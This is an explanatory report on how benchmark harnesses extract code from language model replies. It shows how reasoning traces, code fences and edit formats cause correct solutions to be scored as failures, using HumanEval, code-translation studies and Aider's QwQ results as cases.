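# Code extraction failures in benchmarks of reasoning models

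## How a coding benchmark turns a model's reply into a score

A coding benchmark is a set of programming problems with automatic tests, which researchers use to compare how well language models write code. The tests need a program to run, but a model returns text that often includes explanation around the program. Software called the *harness* sends the benchmark's prompts to the model, extracts answers from the replies and scores them. The part of the harness that picks out the code is the *extractor*. If it picks the wrong text, a correct solution fails its tests and the model's score comes out too low.

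Reasoning models make this mistake more likely. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers. Many models put this *reasoning trace* between opening and closing "think" tags. The *final answer* is the part of the reply after the trace, and only this part should count towards the score. But the trace tends to contain draft functions and remarks about them, which a simple search for code can easily take for the solution.

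### When the model only had to continue a function

Early benchmarks hardly needed an extractor. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced HumanEval, 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The prompt was the top of a Python file: a header, the first line of a function, and a docstring, the description programmers put beneath that line. The model, Codex, had trained on 159 GB of Python files from GitHub, and it continued the prompt as it would any other source file. It would otherwise have gone on to write more functions, so sampling stopped when a new line began with `class`, `def`, `if`, `print` or a comment sign.

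That stop rule made a separate extractor mostly unnecessary. The body of a Python function is indented, so a `def` at the left margin shows that the function has ended and that everything before it is the answer. OpenAI's *human eval*, the harness that accompanied the paper, therefore takes a "completion only without the prompt" for each problem and records the result as "passed", "timed out" or "failed".

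Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, publishes an adaptation of OpenAI's code for the execution step. The code runs the solution and its tests as a single program. The result is "passed" if the program finishes, "timed out" if it exceeds the time limit, and "failed" followed by Python's error message if it raises any other exception. Both a wrong answer, which fails an assertion in the tests, and text that is not valid Python, which raises a `SyntaxError`, are therefore recorded as "failed".

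The usual headline number is *pass@1*, the share of problems for which a single sampled solution passes all tests. One sample per problem gives a noisy estimate, so Chen and colleagues drew *n* samples for each problem, counted the *c* correct ones, and computed the more general pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* samples is correct:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

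For *k* = 1 the bracket reduces to *c/n*. Inspect Evals' *HumanEval*, a current implementation of the benchmark, takes five samples per problem by default, so a problem with three correct samples contributes 0.6 to pass@1 and 0.9 to pass@2. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100 samples each.

### Why chat models need an extractor

A chat model given a HumanEval prompt may well reply with "Here is the function:", a blank line, and then the whole function, starting at `def`. The old stop rule would cut this reply off at `def` and keep only the introductory line. Harnesses for chat models therefore let the model finish its reply, then search the text for the program.

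Benchmarks also use prompts to limit replies to code. Inspect Evals puts an instruction before each problem that the response "should only contain the code for this function". In *LiveCodeBench*, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) told models to return only the program and to put it between backticks. In Markdown, the light markup that chat models write in, a line of three backticks, called a *code fence*, opens or closes a block of code. Base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants, do not follow such formats easily, so Jain and colleagues included one worked example in the prompt, expressly to avoid trouble with formatting and answer extraction.

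Code may still need to be extracted from a reply even when the prompt asks for code alone. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, asked seven models for "ONLY the Python code, no explanations, no markdown formatting" and still needed a three-stage extractor. It deleted reasoning traces, took the code from between the fences (even if the closing fence was missing), and restored the function's first line if the model had sent only the body. According to EvalPlus, a toolkit that adds many more tests to HumanEval, generated text may not compile because it contains lines of natural language. EvalPlus supplies one tool to clean the text and another to check whether the code is valid before and after cleaning, since cleaning can damage good code.

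### One reply from prompt to score

In an invented example, the harness prompts a model to write a Python function, `sum_even(nums)`, that returns the sum of the even numbers in a list. The prompt does not specify a format for the reply.

The prompt goes to the *serving software*, the program that runs a model and returns its replies. The model generates its reply token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) until it ends the reply or reaches a token limit.

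Next, either the serving software or the benchmark harness has to remove the reasoning trace. vLLM, a widely used serving program, can split a reply into a `reasoning` field and a `content` field, as its manual page *Reasoning Outputs* describes. It does this only on its online chat interfaces, and only if the operator has chosen a parser that fits the model, because tag formats differ between model families. Without such a split, the harness receives one long string and has to cut out the trace itself.

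Suppose the removal worked, but the model was still thinking aloud when it began its final answer:

```text
Wait, the list could be empty. But sum() returns 0 then, so this is fine.

def sum_even(nums):
    return sum(n for n in nums if n % 2 == 0)
```

The function is correct, but the extractor needs a rule for finding it. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026), a study in which language models write small simulators as code, uses a typical one. Its extractor takes the first fenced block with a Python label. If there is none, it takes the first fenced block with any other label, and if the reply has no fenced block, it takes the whole reply. Other harnesses choose differently when a reply has several blocks. The reply above has no fences, so under the study's rule all of it becomes the program, and the harness appends the tests and runs the result.

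"Wait, the list could be empty" on line 1 is not valid Python, so the interpreter raises `SyntaxError: invalid syntax` before it defines `sum_even` or runs any tests, and the harness records the problem as failed. The harness in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* executes a reply it cannot parse like any other and gives it an accuracy of 0.0. A parsing failure does not trigger a new request to the model.

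Extraction can fail even when a model puts its code in a fenced block, because Markdown opens and closes a block with the same three backticks. If a model wraps its entire reply in one fenced block and puts a fenced program inside, the fence meant to close the program closes the outer block instead. A parser that follows the Markdown standard then extracts a block of mixed prose and code. In *LatentMD*, Lee and Kang (2026) tested nine models on prompts designed to provoke such collisions. In 38.0% of the complete replies to the main set of prompts, the content was right but the fences were wrong. This figure doesn't estimate how often coding benchmarks fail to extract a working program, because many of the prompts demanded nested blocks and Lee and Kang didn't test whether the code worked. They counted content as right if it had the expected headings, code label and number of blocks. They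 also switched off the models' reasoning modes, so none of the fence errors came from reasoning traces.

### Four causes of the same zero

The `sum_even` reply failed because of an *extraction error*, which occurs when a reply contains a gradable solution but the extractor returns nothing or the wrong text. Three other faults can lead to the same result.

A *format violation* is a reply that breaks an output format the prompt asked for, whether or not its code is correct. *Truncation* means the reply stops at the token limit. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* describes reasoning tokens, which its models use in addition to ordinary input and output tokens. A model can use up its allowance on reasoning tokens before writing any final answer. A *capability error* occurs when the extractor delivers the model's intended solution intact, but the solution is wrong.

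| Cause | Reply to the `sum_even` problem | Python's error |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction error | Correct function, but the extractor also takes the sentence above it | `SyntaxError` |
| Format violation | Prompt demands a fenced block; the model sends the correct function without fences, and the extractor accepts only fenced code | `NameError`, because the program is empty |
| Truncation | Reply stops in the middle of the trace | `NameError`, because the program is empty |
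| Capability error | Complete function, extracted intact, that adds up the odd numbers | `AssertionError` |

Each of these replies scores zero. The error type suggests the cause but doesn't prove it, since the model may have written invalid Python itself. The categories can also overlap. The unfenced function in the table breaks the prompt's format, but it is also an extraction error, because a more tolerant extractor would have found working code. Whether zero is the right score depends on what the benchmark is for. Zero is reasonable if the benchmark tests whether other software can use the model's output directly, but wrong if it tests whether the model can program.

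More detailed verdicts help a little in identifying extraction failures. *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026) submitted extracted code to the programming site LeetCode, which reports compile errors separately from wrong answers. Either the model or the extractor can cause a compile error, and determining which one did requires the original reply, so *Beyond Pass Rate* kept every reply.

Some zeros are caused by the company hosting the model rather than by the model or the harness. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, tested the same open models through several hosting companies on a multiple-choice science test. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off replies even though the model had not reached its token limit, and others enforced a lower limit than they advertised. In this comparison, Epoch AI retried a sample up to three times after an error before counting it as failed.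 For its benchmarking hub, by contrast, it makes sure that no errors remain before it reports a score, except in pathological cases.

### What extraction errors do to the score

Let *p* be the share of replies that contain correct code, and *e* the share of those that the extractor delivers intact. If damaged code never passes the tests, the measured score is

$$\text{score} = p \times e$$

If a model solves a fraction *p* of the problems and the benchmark correctly extracts the code from a fraction *e* of those solutions, the model's score is *pe*. The true error rate is 1 − *p* and the measured one is 1 − *pe*, so extraction failures add *p*(1 − *e*) to the error rate. With *p* = 0.80 and *e* = 0.90, the score is 0.72 and the error rate rises from 20% to 28%. Two in seven of the recorded failures are then correct solutions.

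Extraction faults account for a larger share of the recorded failures when the model is better. At *p* = 0.95 and the same *e*, the score is 0.855. The model got 5% of the problems wrong but the harness records 14.5% as failures, so about two thirds of the recorded failures come from the extractor. On a benchmark that strong models have nearly solved, a modest extraction fault can cause more failures than the models' own mistakes.

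If *e* were the same for every model, all scores would shrink in proportion and the order would survive. It need not be the same. A model that writes long traces, or likes to comment on its code, gives a given extractor more chances to go wrong than a terse one does. Suppose the extractor handles the first model less well than before, at *e* = 0.85, and a weaker but tidier model joins the comparison:

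| | Correct code (*p*) | Extracted intact (*e*) | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.680 |
| Model B | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.713 |

Model A is eight points better than Model B at programming but scores about three points lower. A falls behind B once its *e* drops below roughly 0.89. At the earlier value of 0.90, A still leads, but by less than one point, or about one problem on HumanEval.

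Taking several samples per problem can hide the loss. If a model solves each problem with probability 0.80 per sample and each correct sample survives extraction with probability 0.90, independently of the others, then at least one of five samples passes 99.8% of the time. Extraction failures would barely change pass@5, but pass@1 would be eight points too low. This calculation depends heavily on independence, and an extractor that fails on one reply to a problem may fail on the next for the same reason.

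Arimbur measured a drop of about this size in Qwen3 32B, a model that can answer with its thinking mode on or off. It solved 144 HumanEval problems (87.8%) at the first attempt with thinking off, and 123 (75.0%) with thinking on. Arimbur attributes the drop to long traces, which "contaminate the code output" and cause syntax errors. In writing on benchmarks, "contamination" usually means that test problems have leaked into a model's training data, but from here on it means reasoning text in extracted code. If thinking left the model's skill unchanged and nothing else went wrong, *e* would be 123/144, or about 0.85. If thinking made the model better at programming, *e* would be lower still.

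Arimbur then sent the error messages back to the model and let it try again, up to four times. This recovered 23 of the 41 failed problems. Arimbur attributes the other 18 to API errors (failed calls to the hosted model) or persistent extraction faults. But some of them were probably too hard for the model, since it left 12 problems unsolved after the same number of attempts with thinking off.

The same study may also rank two models in the wrong order. On the first attempt, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's flagship reasoning model at the time, solved 73.2% of HumanEval, while the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86.6%. Arimbur attributes Pro's low first score to reasoning traces that "occasionally interfere with code extraction". But Flash also produces reasoning tokens, and it still led by 96.3% to 90.2% after the repair rounds, so extraction may explain only part of the gap.

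## Eleven models translating code: scores with and without extraction

Extraction could already determine a model's score before reasoning models appeared. In *Output Format Biases in the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Macedo, Tian and colleagues (2024) had eleven language models translate programs between programming languages, and scored them with and without an extractor. These models wrote no reasoning traces, but their ordinary explanations, such as notes on how the translated program works, interfered with extraction.

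All eleven were open models trained to follow instructions. They came from four families (CodeLlama, WizardCoder, Magicoder and Mixtral) and had between 1 billion and 46.7 billion parameters. The 3,820 translation tasks came from CodeNet, a collection of programming-contest solutions, and covered all 20 directions between C, C++, Go, Java and Python. Each program reads input and prints a result, so the harness could run a translation on a test input and check the output. The share of translations that pass is called *computational accuracy*, which amounts to pass@1 when there is one reply per task, as here. CodeNet has only one test per program, so some translations that passed may still be faulty.

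### What the replies looked like

The main prompt, which Macedo and colleagues call the vanilla prompt, told the model that it was a skilled developer and must respond with code in the target language only. They sorted a sample of 440 replies by hand and found three formats:

| Format | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Bare code, with no fences | 43.9% |
| Code between an opening and a closing fence | 52.5% |
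| Code with a closing fence but no opening one | 3.6% |

Each format occurred with and without added prose, making six combinations. A compiler accepts only bare code without added prose, which made up 26.4% of the replies. The models added text in 59.3% of replies, despite instructions to return only code.

A plainer prompt, which didn't ask for code alone, produced cleaner replies. Only 32.7% contained added text, and 59.5% could run unedited. This doesn't prove that asking for code alone made the replies worse, because the prompts differed in other ways. The plainer one ended with the name of the target language and the word "Code:", which encourages the model to continue with a program, much as HumanEval's prompts did.

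According to the paper's abstract, between 26.4% and 73.7% of outputs need processing. The lower figure appears to be a mistake, because 26.4% is the share that needs *no* processing under the vanilla prompt. The share that needs processing is 73.6% under that prompt and 40.5% under the plainer one.

### Three ways to score a translation

Macedo and colleagues then ran all 3,820 tasks under three conditions. In the first, the harness compiled or ran each unedited reply to the vanilla prompt. In the second, the prompt was the same, but the harness first applied a regular expression (a pattern for searching text) that captured the contents of the first fenced block and dropped any language label. If the expression found no fenced block, the task failed. The third condition used the same expression with a "controlled" prompt, which asked for code between triple backticks and supplied the opening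 fence, so the model only had to write the program and close the block.

The table gives the percentage of translations that passed their test.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Vanilla prompt, no extraction | Vanilla prompt, expression | Controlled prompt, expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama Instruct (7) | 18.30 | 1.83 | 33.27 |
| CodeLlama Instruct (13) | 18.51 | 0 | 38.12 |
| CodeLlama Instruct (34) | 5.18 | 13.17 | 34.06 |
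| Magicoder-CL (7) | 0 | 32.02 | 37.33 |
| Magicoder-S-CL (7) | 0 | 43.12 | 43.30 |
| Mixtral 8x7B (46.7) | 1.28 | 35.60 | 0 |
| WizardCoder (1) | 0.03 | 17.25 | 18.61 |
| WizardCoder (3) | 0.55 | 29.92 | 32.28 |
| WizardCoder Python (7) | 10.13 | 15.79 | 34.11 |
| WizardCoder Python (13) | 0.10 | 27.64 | 36.20 |
| WizardCoder Python (34) | 0 | 15.42 | 43.85 |
| **Average** | **4.92** | **20.98** | **31.92** |

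The average rose more than sixfold from the first condition to the third. (The text of the 2024 version gives an average accuracy of 35.74%, but its results table lists that number as a compilation rate.) Most of the gain came from programs that had previously failed to compile. The average compilation rate rose from 7.95% to 35.74% and then to 52.19%, while about 60% of the programs that compiled passed in each condition. This is consistent with the conditions changing how much code reached the compiler intact, but not the quality of the code.

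The controlled prompt might also have made the models translate better, since it changed what they were asked. Magicoder-S-CL provides a check because it fenced its code under either prompt, so the expression found a match in about 99% of its replies both times. Its accuracy barely moved, from 43.12% to 43.30%, which suggests that the new prompt didn't improve the code, at least for this model.

A different model leads in each condition. Without extraction, the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama comes first, and WizardCoder Python 34B is among three models that score zero. Macedo and colleagues read 350 replies from each of those three and found that every one contained added text or a format other than bare code. With the expression alone, Magicoder-S-CL leads. With the controlled prompt as well, WizardCoder Python 34B moves from joint last to first, at 43.85%. Its lead over Magicoder-S-CL is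 only about 21 programs out of 3,820, so the order of the top two means little, but the scores without extraction did not show that either model could translate code well.

The second column also shows that extraction can lower a model's score. The two smaller CodeLlama models usually sent bare code, as the vanilla prompt had asked. The regular expression found a fenced block in only 6.6% of the 7B model's replies and 0.7% of the 13B model's, and the harness counted the rest as failures. As a result, CodeLlama 13B fell from first place to a score of zero.

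Falling back to the whole reply, as in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, would have prevented this. A reply that runs unchanged will hardly ever contain a fenced block, so the passes in the first two columns should come from almost entirely different replies. Adding the two columns' averages suggests that an expression with a fallback would have scored about 26% on the vanilla prompt, five points more than the expression alone.

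### How Mixtral fell to zero

The controlled prompt raised the score of every model except Mixtral, which dropped from 35.60% to 0%. Mixtral didn't continue the block that the prompt had opened. It opened a block of its own, wrote the program there and closed it. Macedo and colleagues call this format "re-wrapped" code. With an invented reply, the text that the expression searched would look like this:

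| Line | Written by | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt | Opening fence |
| 2 | Mixtral | "Here is the Java version:" |
| 3 | Mixtral | Opening fence with the label `java` |
| 4 | Mixtral | The translated program |
| 5 | Mixtral | Closing fence |

The expression started at the prompt's fence on line 1 and treated the next fence, on line 3, as the end of the block. It therefore captured the sentence on line 2 instead of the program, and the harness recorded a failed translation.

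Lines 2 to 5 contain one correctly fenced program, which the same expression would have found if the search had started at line 2. The error came from treating the prompt's fence as part of the reply, which works only if the model continues the block. When the prompt didn't open a fence, the expression found a match in 82.2% of Mixtral's replies, and more than a third of its translations passed.

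Macedo and colleagues tested their extractor before the full run, on 440 replies to the controlled prompt. Of these replies, the expression matched something in 95.45% (the *match success rate*) and captured source code in 92.73% (the *code extraction success rate*). The difference is 12 replies, all from Mixtral.

One model can fail completely without lowering the overall extraction rate much. If the sample contained 40 replies from each of the eleven models, the extractor could miss every program from one of them and still reach 90.9%. The reported rate of 92.73% is slightly higher, so if the split was even, some of Mixtral's sampled replies must have counted as successful extractions, although its compilation rate in the full run was 0%.

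Mixtral's score of zero made the fault easy to notice, and a reading of 350 replies confirmed that none had the expected format. A partial failure would have been harder to spot. If Mixtral had re-wrapped its code in only a fifth of its replies (an *e* of 0.8 in the earlier formula), it would have scored about 28%, a plausible score for a weaker model.

### Later work on code translation

Macedo and colleagues published an extended version in October 2025. Its abstract repeats the main figures, including the doubtful 26.4% and the extraction success rate of 92.73% for the eleven open models. They added five closed models, whose output formats also vary. They also added scores such as BLEU, which compare a translation's text with a reference solution, and found that stray text distorts these too, so scoring translations without running them doesn't avoid the extraction problem.

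*CodeTransBenchmark* (Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication. It tested eight open models, none of them reasoning models, on twelve language pairs and compared four extraction methods under a single prompt. The prompt included a worked example with fenced code and, like the controlled prompt, ended with an opening fence.

The simplest extraction method deletes the code fences and keeps everything else. The next also removes text that starts with a known introductory phrase. A third treats the reply as a continuation of the prompt's code block, so it puts the opening fence back in front of the reply and extracts the block's contents. The last, called flexible extraction, scores every line, adding points for brackets, operators and programming keywords and subtracting points for bullet points and typical openings of an explanation. It uses the scores to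 separate code from prose and to restore missing fences.

| Model | Delete fences | Also delete known phrases | Assume the block continues | Flexible extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral | 23.68 | 53.30 | 53.57 | 56.29 |
| Dolphin-Mixtral | 24.43 | 26.02 | 25.25 | 27.53 |
| Mixtral | 15.61 | 21.52 | 5.40 | 23.14 |
| Llama 3 | 11.25 | 17.41 | 0.00 | 17.91 |
| Phi-3 | 8.86 | 8.86 | 0.00 | 9.75 |

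The assumption that a model will continue the code block failed on Mixtral again, though less completely than in 2024, and Llama 3 and Phi-3 scored zero under it. Kowalczuk and colleagues explain that these models tend to begin with a remark about the code instead. Codestral, which was trained specifically for code, lost less than three points compared with flexible extraction. An evaluator who had developed the method on Codestral would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

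The ranking changed here too. With only the fences deleted, Codestral came just behind Dolphin-Mixtral, but with flexible extraction it scored twice as high. Flexible extraction raised the average over all eight models by 7.31 points, or about 53%. More than half of that gain came from Codestral, and the list of known phrases was enough to produce most of the gain. Line scoring was the best method for every model, but it added only 1.4 points on average beyond the list.

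How often stray text causes trouble depends heavily on the model. In *Beyond Translation Accuracy*, Rabbi, Saha and Yang (2026) ran 6,164 translations with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Coder and Magicoder. When the prompt explicitly ruled out natural language, prose contaminated fewer than 1% of outputs from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Coder, and about 5% from Magicoder. These rates are far below the 59% in the 2024 study by Macedo and colleagues, but they may not be comparable, because Macedo and colleagues counted added text anywhere in a reply, while Rabbi and colleagues describe prose mixed in with the code.

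The two papers also disagree about whether the evaluation or the model is at fault. Macedo and colleagues treat unexpected formats as a source of bias in the evaluation. Rabbi and colleagues call a failure "evaluation-induced" only if it disappears when the evaluator corrects the test set-up without changing the translated code, and they class prose in the output as model behaviour. Under this report's definitions, a reply containing such prose can be both an extraction error and a format violation.

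Their manual inspection of 150 failed GPT-4o translations also found correct translations that were marked as failures for reasons no extractor can fix. For example, a correct C program that uses math functions may not build unless the harness passes the compiler the `-lm` option, which links the math library.

Other translation benchmarks handle irregular replies differently. *SafeTrans*, which translates C into Rust, counts a reply in the wrong format as a "generation error", separate from a compilation error, but it puts prompts that are too long for the model in the same category. *TREAT* (2025) extracts the code directly if a reply has exactly one fenced block and otherwise asks a second language model to find the intended program. This handles unanticipated formats, but the second model can also correct the code while copying it, which would inflate the first model's score.

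No published study appears to have repeated the comparison with reasoning models. *SACTOR* (2025) used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to translate C into Rust. On CodeNet programs, the success rate was 86% for a first, literal translation and 84% for a second step that rewrote the result in idiomatic Rust. These rates describe the whole procedure, which allowed up to six attempts at the idiomatic version. If the extractor mishandled one reply, a later attempt could still succeed, and the final rate would not show the extraction failure.

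## QwQ on the Aider code-editing benchmark

Unlike the translation benchmarks, which required a complete program, Aider's benchmark requires changes to an existing file, so the harness has to find the code in the reply and work out where it belongs. Aider is Paul Gauthier's open-source command-line tool for editing code by chatting with a language model. Its leaderboards show the share of exercises each model solved and the share in which it kept to the requested output format, so readers can check whether formatting explains a low score. In December 2024 Gauthier blamed formatting for the low score of QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team.

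### How Aider scores an edit

The benchmark consists of 133 Python exercises from Exercism, a site for practising programming. According to Aider's *GPT code editing benchmarks*, the model receives the instructions and a stub file that names the functions or classes to write. Aider applies the model's edits to the file and runs unit tests that the model never sees. If any test fails, Aider sends the model the first 50 lines of error output and allows one more attempt. The score counts exercises solved on either attempt, so it can be higher than pass@1.

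The model has to present its edits in a set format. In the "whole" format it returns the complete updated file in a fenced block, with the file's name on the line above. In the "diff" format it returns only the passages to change, each with its replacement. For a file containing an unfinished `sum_even` function, a diff edit might look like this (without the fences around it):

```text
sum_even.py
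<<<<<<< SEARCH
    pass
=======
    return sum(n for n in nums if n % 2 == 0)
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

Aider's *Edit formats* calls "whole" the simplest format, though it is slow and costly because the model must retype the entire file to change a few lines. A diff edit is shorter, but the text under SEARCH has to match the file. However, Aider tries looser matching if the text doesn't match exactly, and it accepts several kinds of fence, according to OpenOxide's *Edit Formats*, a developers' guide based on Aider's source code.

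If Aider still can't apply an edit, it reports the error to the model and requests a corrected version. Aider's *Code editing leaderboard* shows the share of exercises in which the model followed the format. An exercise with even one malformed reply counts as non-compliant, even if the model then corrects the edit and passes the tests.

The column therefore counts format violations, many of which don't stop the model from completing the task. The clearest evidence comes from Aider's refactoring benchmark, in which models reorganise 89 long methods from large Python classes. Gauthier's *Refactoring leaderboard* reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview completed 75.3% of these tasks but used the correct format in only 57.3%, so it must have completed at least 16 tasks despite a malformed reply. Gemini 1.5 Pro completed 49.4% but used the correct format in just 7.9%.

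### How much of QwQ's score could format explain?

QwQ solved 42.1% of the 133 exercises in the "whole" format. Gauthier then tried it in Aider's *architect* mode, in which one model, the architect, describes a solution in any form, and a second model, the editor, turns the description into edits that Aider can apply. Gauthier had introduced this mode because o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini reasoned well but often failed to format their edits properly, according to Aider's *Separating code reasoning and editing* (2024).

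With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct as the editor, QwQ's score rose to 73.6%. This editor is an ordinary model without a reasoning trace, and it scored 71.4% on its own. Aider's *QwQ is a code architect, not an editor* (2024) gives these results:

| Model | Exercises solved | Correct format | Edit format |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 79.7% | 93.2% | diff |
| QwQ with Qwen as editor | 73.6% | 100.0% | architect |
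| Qwen alone | 71.4% | 94.7% | diff |
| o1-mini | 70.7% | 90.0% | whole |
| QwQ alone | 42.1% | 91.0% | whole |

Aider found malformed replies from QwQ in only 12 exercises, a format rate of 91.0%, although the post describes QwQ as "unable to comply with even the simplest editing format". QwQ solved 56 exercises. A perfect extractor would have raised that to at most 68, or 51.1%, and the gain could be smaller because QwQ may have corrected some of the malformed replies and already received credit for them. The violations that Aider detected can therefore explain at most nine of the 31.5 points between QwQ's solo score and its score with an editor.

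The o1-mini result supports the same conclusion. That model used the same edit format as QwQ and had a slightly lower format rate, yet it scored 70.7%. When o1-mini used "diff" instead, its format rate rose to 100% and its score fell to 61.1%. This may be because a harder format can make the code itself worse, as Gauthier had found with earlier GPT models. Changing the format can therefore change the score even if the extractor works perfectly.

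### What a format check can miss

In the "whole" format, as OpenOxide's guide describes it, Aider's parser splits the reply at the fences, takes the file name from the line above the block, and writes the contents to that file without checking whether they are a complete solution. A 91.0% format rate therefore doesn't mean that Aider extracted the right code 91.0% of the time.

Suppose an exercise requires two functions, `sum_even` and `sum_odd`. While reasoning, a model might draft only `sum_even` in a fenced block under the file's name. If Aider writes this block to the file, `sum_odd` disappears and the tests fail. If the finished file is elsewhere in the reply, this is an extraction error, but the format column does not show it because the reply still counts as well formed.

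Gauthier wrote custom parsers that discarded QwQ's thinking and kept only the "final" solution, but none improved the results significantly. This is evidence against stray reasoning text as the main cause, although the post includes no scores for these trials and no description of how the parsers detected where the thinking ended.

The remaining failures could be capability errors or the result of truncation. Gauthier excluded one hosting company because it limited QwQ to a short context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once), but didn't say in the post how many replies were cut off.

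### Whose skill does the paired score measure?

Qwen can program too, so it may have corrected or ignored QwQ's proposals instead of just copying them into the file. The score of 73.6% may therefore differ from the share of exercises for which QwQ proposed a correct solution.

QwQ's results with other editors help distinguish between these possibilities. The table compares those results with o1-preview's in the same role. All scores are percentages of exercises solved, and the last column is the difference between the pair's score and the editor's score when working alone.

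| Architect | Editor | Editor alone | Pair | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 71.4 | 73.6 | +2.2 |
| QwQ | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 75.2 | 71.4 | −3.8 |
| QwQ | DeepSeek V2.5 | 72.2 | 67.7 | −4.5 |
| o1-preview | GPT-4o | 71.4 | 80.5 | +9.1 |
| o1-preview | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.4 | 82.7 | +5.3 |
| o1-preview | o1-mini | 70.7 | 85.0 | +14.3 |

Every pair with o1-preview as architect scored at least five points higher than its editor did alone, and came close to or exceeded o1-preview's own 79.7%. QwQ's pairs scored within five points of the editor alone, and two of the three scored lower. So the 73.6% is probably due more to Qwen than to QwQ.

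Even the 2.2-point gain over Qwen alone is doubtful. It amounts to about three exercises, and the formats differed, since Qwen wrote whole files as an editor but diffs in the solo run. In another solo run on Aider's leaderboard, Qwen wrote whole files and scored 72.9%, which reduces the gain from adding QwQ to about one exercise. Yet another solo run, which used diffs through a different host, scored only 65.4%.

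Splitting the work into two steps can also help when the same model serves as both architect and editor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each gained three to five points this way. Gauthier didn't report the same test for Qwen, so Qwen's small gain with QwQ may have come from the extra step.

### NovaSky's reformatting of QwQ's replies

QwQ's results on another benchmark also suggest that it was better at programming than its Aider score indicates. NovaSky, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, used QwQ-32B-Preview's outputs to train its own reasoning model, Sky-T1-32B-Preview, released in January 2025. In NovaSky's evaluation on LiveCodeBench, QwQ and o1-preview were almost level. QwQ solved 90.7% of the easy problems, 56.3% of the medium ones and 17.1% of the hard ones, against 92.9%, 54.9% and 16.3% for o1-preview. On Aider's benchmark, o1-preview led by more than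 37 points. Contest problems and file edits are different tasks, but a gap this wide suggests that something besides programming skill lowered QwQ's Aider score.

NovaSky's *Sky-T1* announcement describes a problem with extracting QwQ's code. On APPS, a collection of programming problems with tests, NovaSky at first had to assume that the solution was in the last code block of the reply, and QwQ's accuracy was about 25%. But QwQ sometimes wrote its code in the middle of the reply, so NovaSky had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite the replies in an easily parsed format. Accuracy then rose above 90%.

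If the rewriting changed only the layout, the last-block rule had extracted fewer than 28% of QwQ's correct solutions intact. That would be a far larger loss than Arimbur's figures for Qwen3 imply. But the announcement covers this in only a few sentences and doesn't give the number of problems behind the percentages. NovaSky also discarded samples that failed their tests, and it is unclear whether the 90% figure was measured before or after this filtering. GPT-4o-mini may have corrected some code while rewriting it, the same risk as in *TREAT*. QwQ also scored much lower on medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems, which is a reason to doubt that it solved over 90% of an unfiltered set, unless the problems were easy.

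NovaSky's observation may explain why Gauthier's parsers didn't help. If QwQ wrote its only complete program in the middle of its reasoning, a parser that kept only the end of the reply would have discarded the program. Finding out how often this happened would require reading QwQ's solo replies on Aider.

### Later pairings

By January 2025 Gauthier had moved to a harder benchmark with 225 exercises in six programming languages. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* page describes the same basic procedure, with two attempts and a separate format rate. Aider (2025) reported that the full o1 gained nothing on this benchmark from using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its editor. Alone, o1 scored 61.7%, although 8.5% of its exercises included a malformed reply. Either o1 corrected its edits in most of these cases, or it would have failed the exercises anyway.

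DeepSeek-R1 did benefit from the same editor. R1 solved 128 exercises alone (56.9%) and 144 with Sonnet (64.0%), while Sonnet alone solved 116. Only seven of R1's solo exercises contained malformed replies, so better formatting can explain at most seven of the 16 extra passes. Sonnet received only R1's final answers. Gauthier noted that runs in which Sonnet also received R1's reasoning appeared to do worse.

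The finished version of QwQ-32B, which Gauthier tested in March 2025, had much more trouble with format. It used "diff" this time, and Aider's leaderboard shows malformed replies in 73 of the 225 exercises. QwQ-32B solved 47 exercises (20.9%) alone. If it had failed all 73 only because of formatting, perfect formatting would have raised that score to 53.3%. With Qwen as its editor, it solved 59 (26.2%), only 12 more, even though the editor made no format errors. Qwen's best solo result was 37, so this time QwQ clearly contributed to the pair's score.

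Small gains from pairing a model with a separate editor model don't always recur. In one set of Aider results, OpenAI's o3 scored 79.6% alone and 82.7% with GPT-4.1 as its editor. In a later set, o3 scored 81.3% alone and 78.2% with the same editor.

### How newer reasoning models handle edit formats

Aider's leaderboard doesn't cover the strongest models of late 2026. Steel.dev, a site that republishes benchmark results, still had GPT-5 at the top of Aider's official figures in June 2026:

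| Model and setting | Exercises solved | Correct format | Edit format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 88.0% | 91.6% | diff |
| o3-pro (high effort) | 84.9% | 97.8% | diff |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (32,000 thinking tokens) | 83.1% | 99.6% | diff-fenced |
| Grok 4 (high effort) | 79.6% | 97.3% | diff |
| Claude Opus 4 (32,000 thinking tokens) | 72.0% | 97.3% | diff |

The "diff-fenced" format puts the file name inside the fence because Gemini models often misplaced it in ordinary "diff". GPT-5 has the highest score in the table but the lowest rate of correct formatting. It failed 27 exercises and produced malformed replies in 19, so formatting errors could have contributed to most of its failures, though it probably passed some of those 19.

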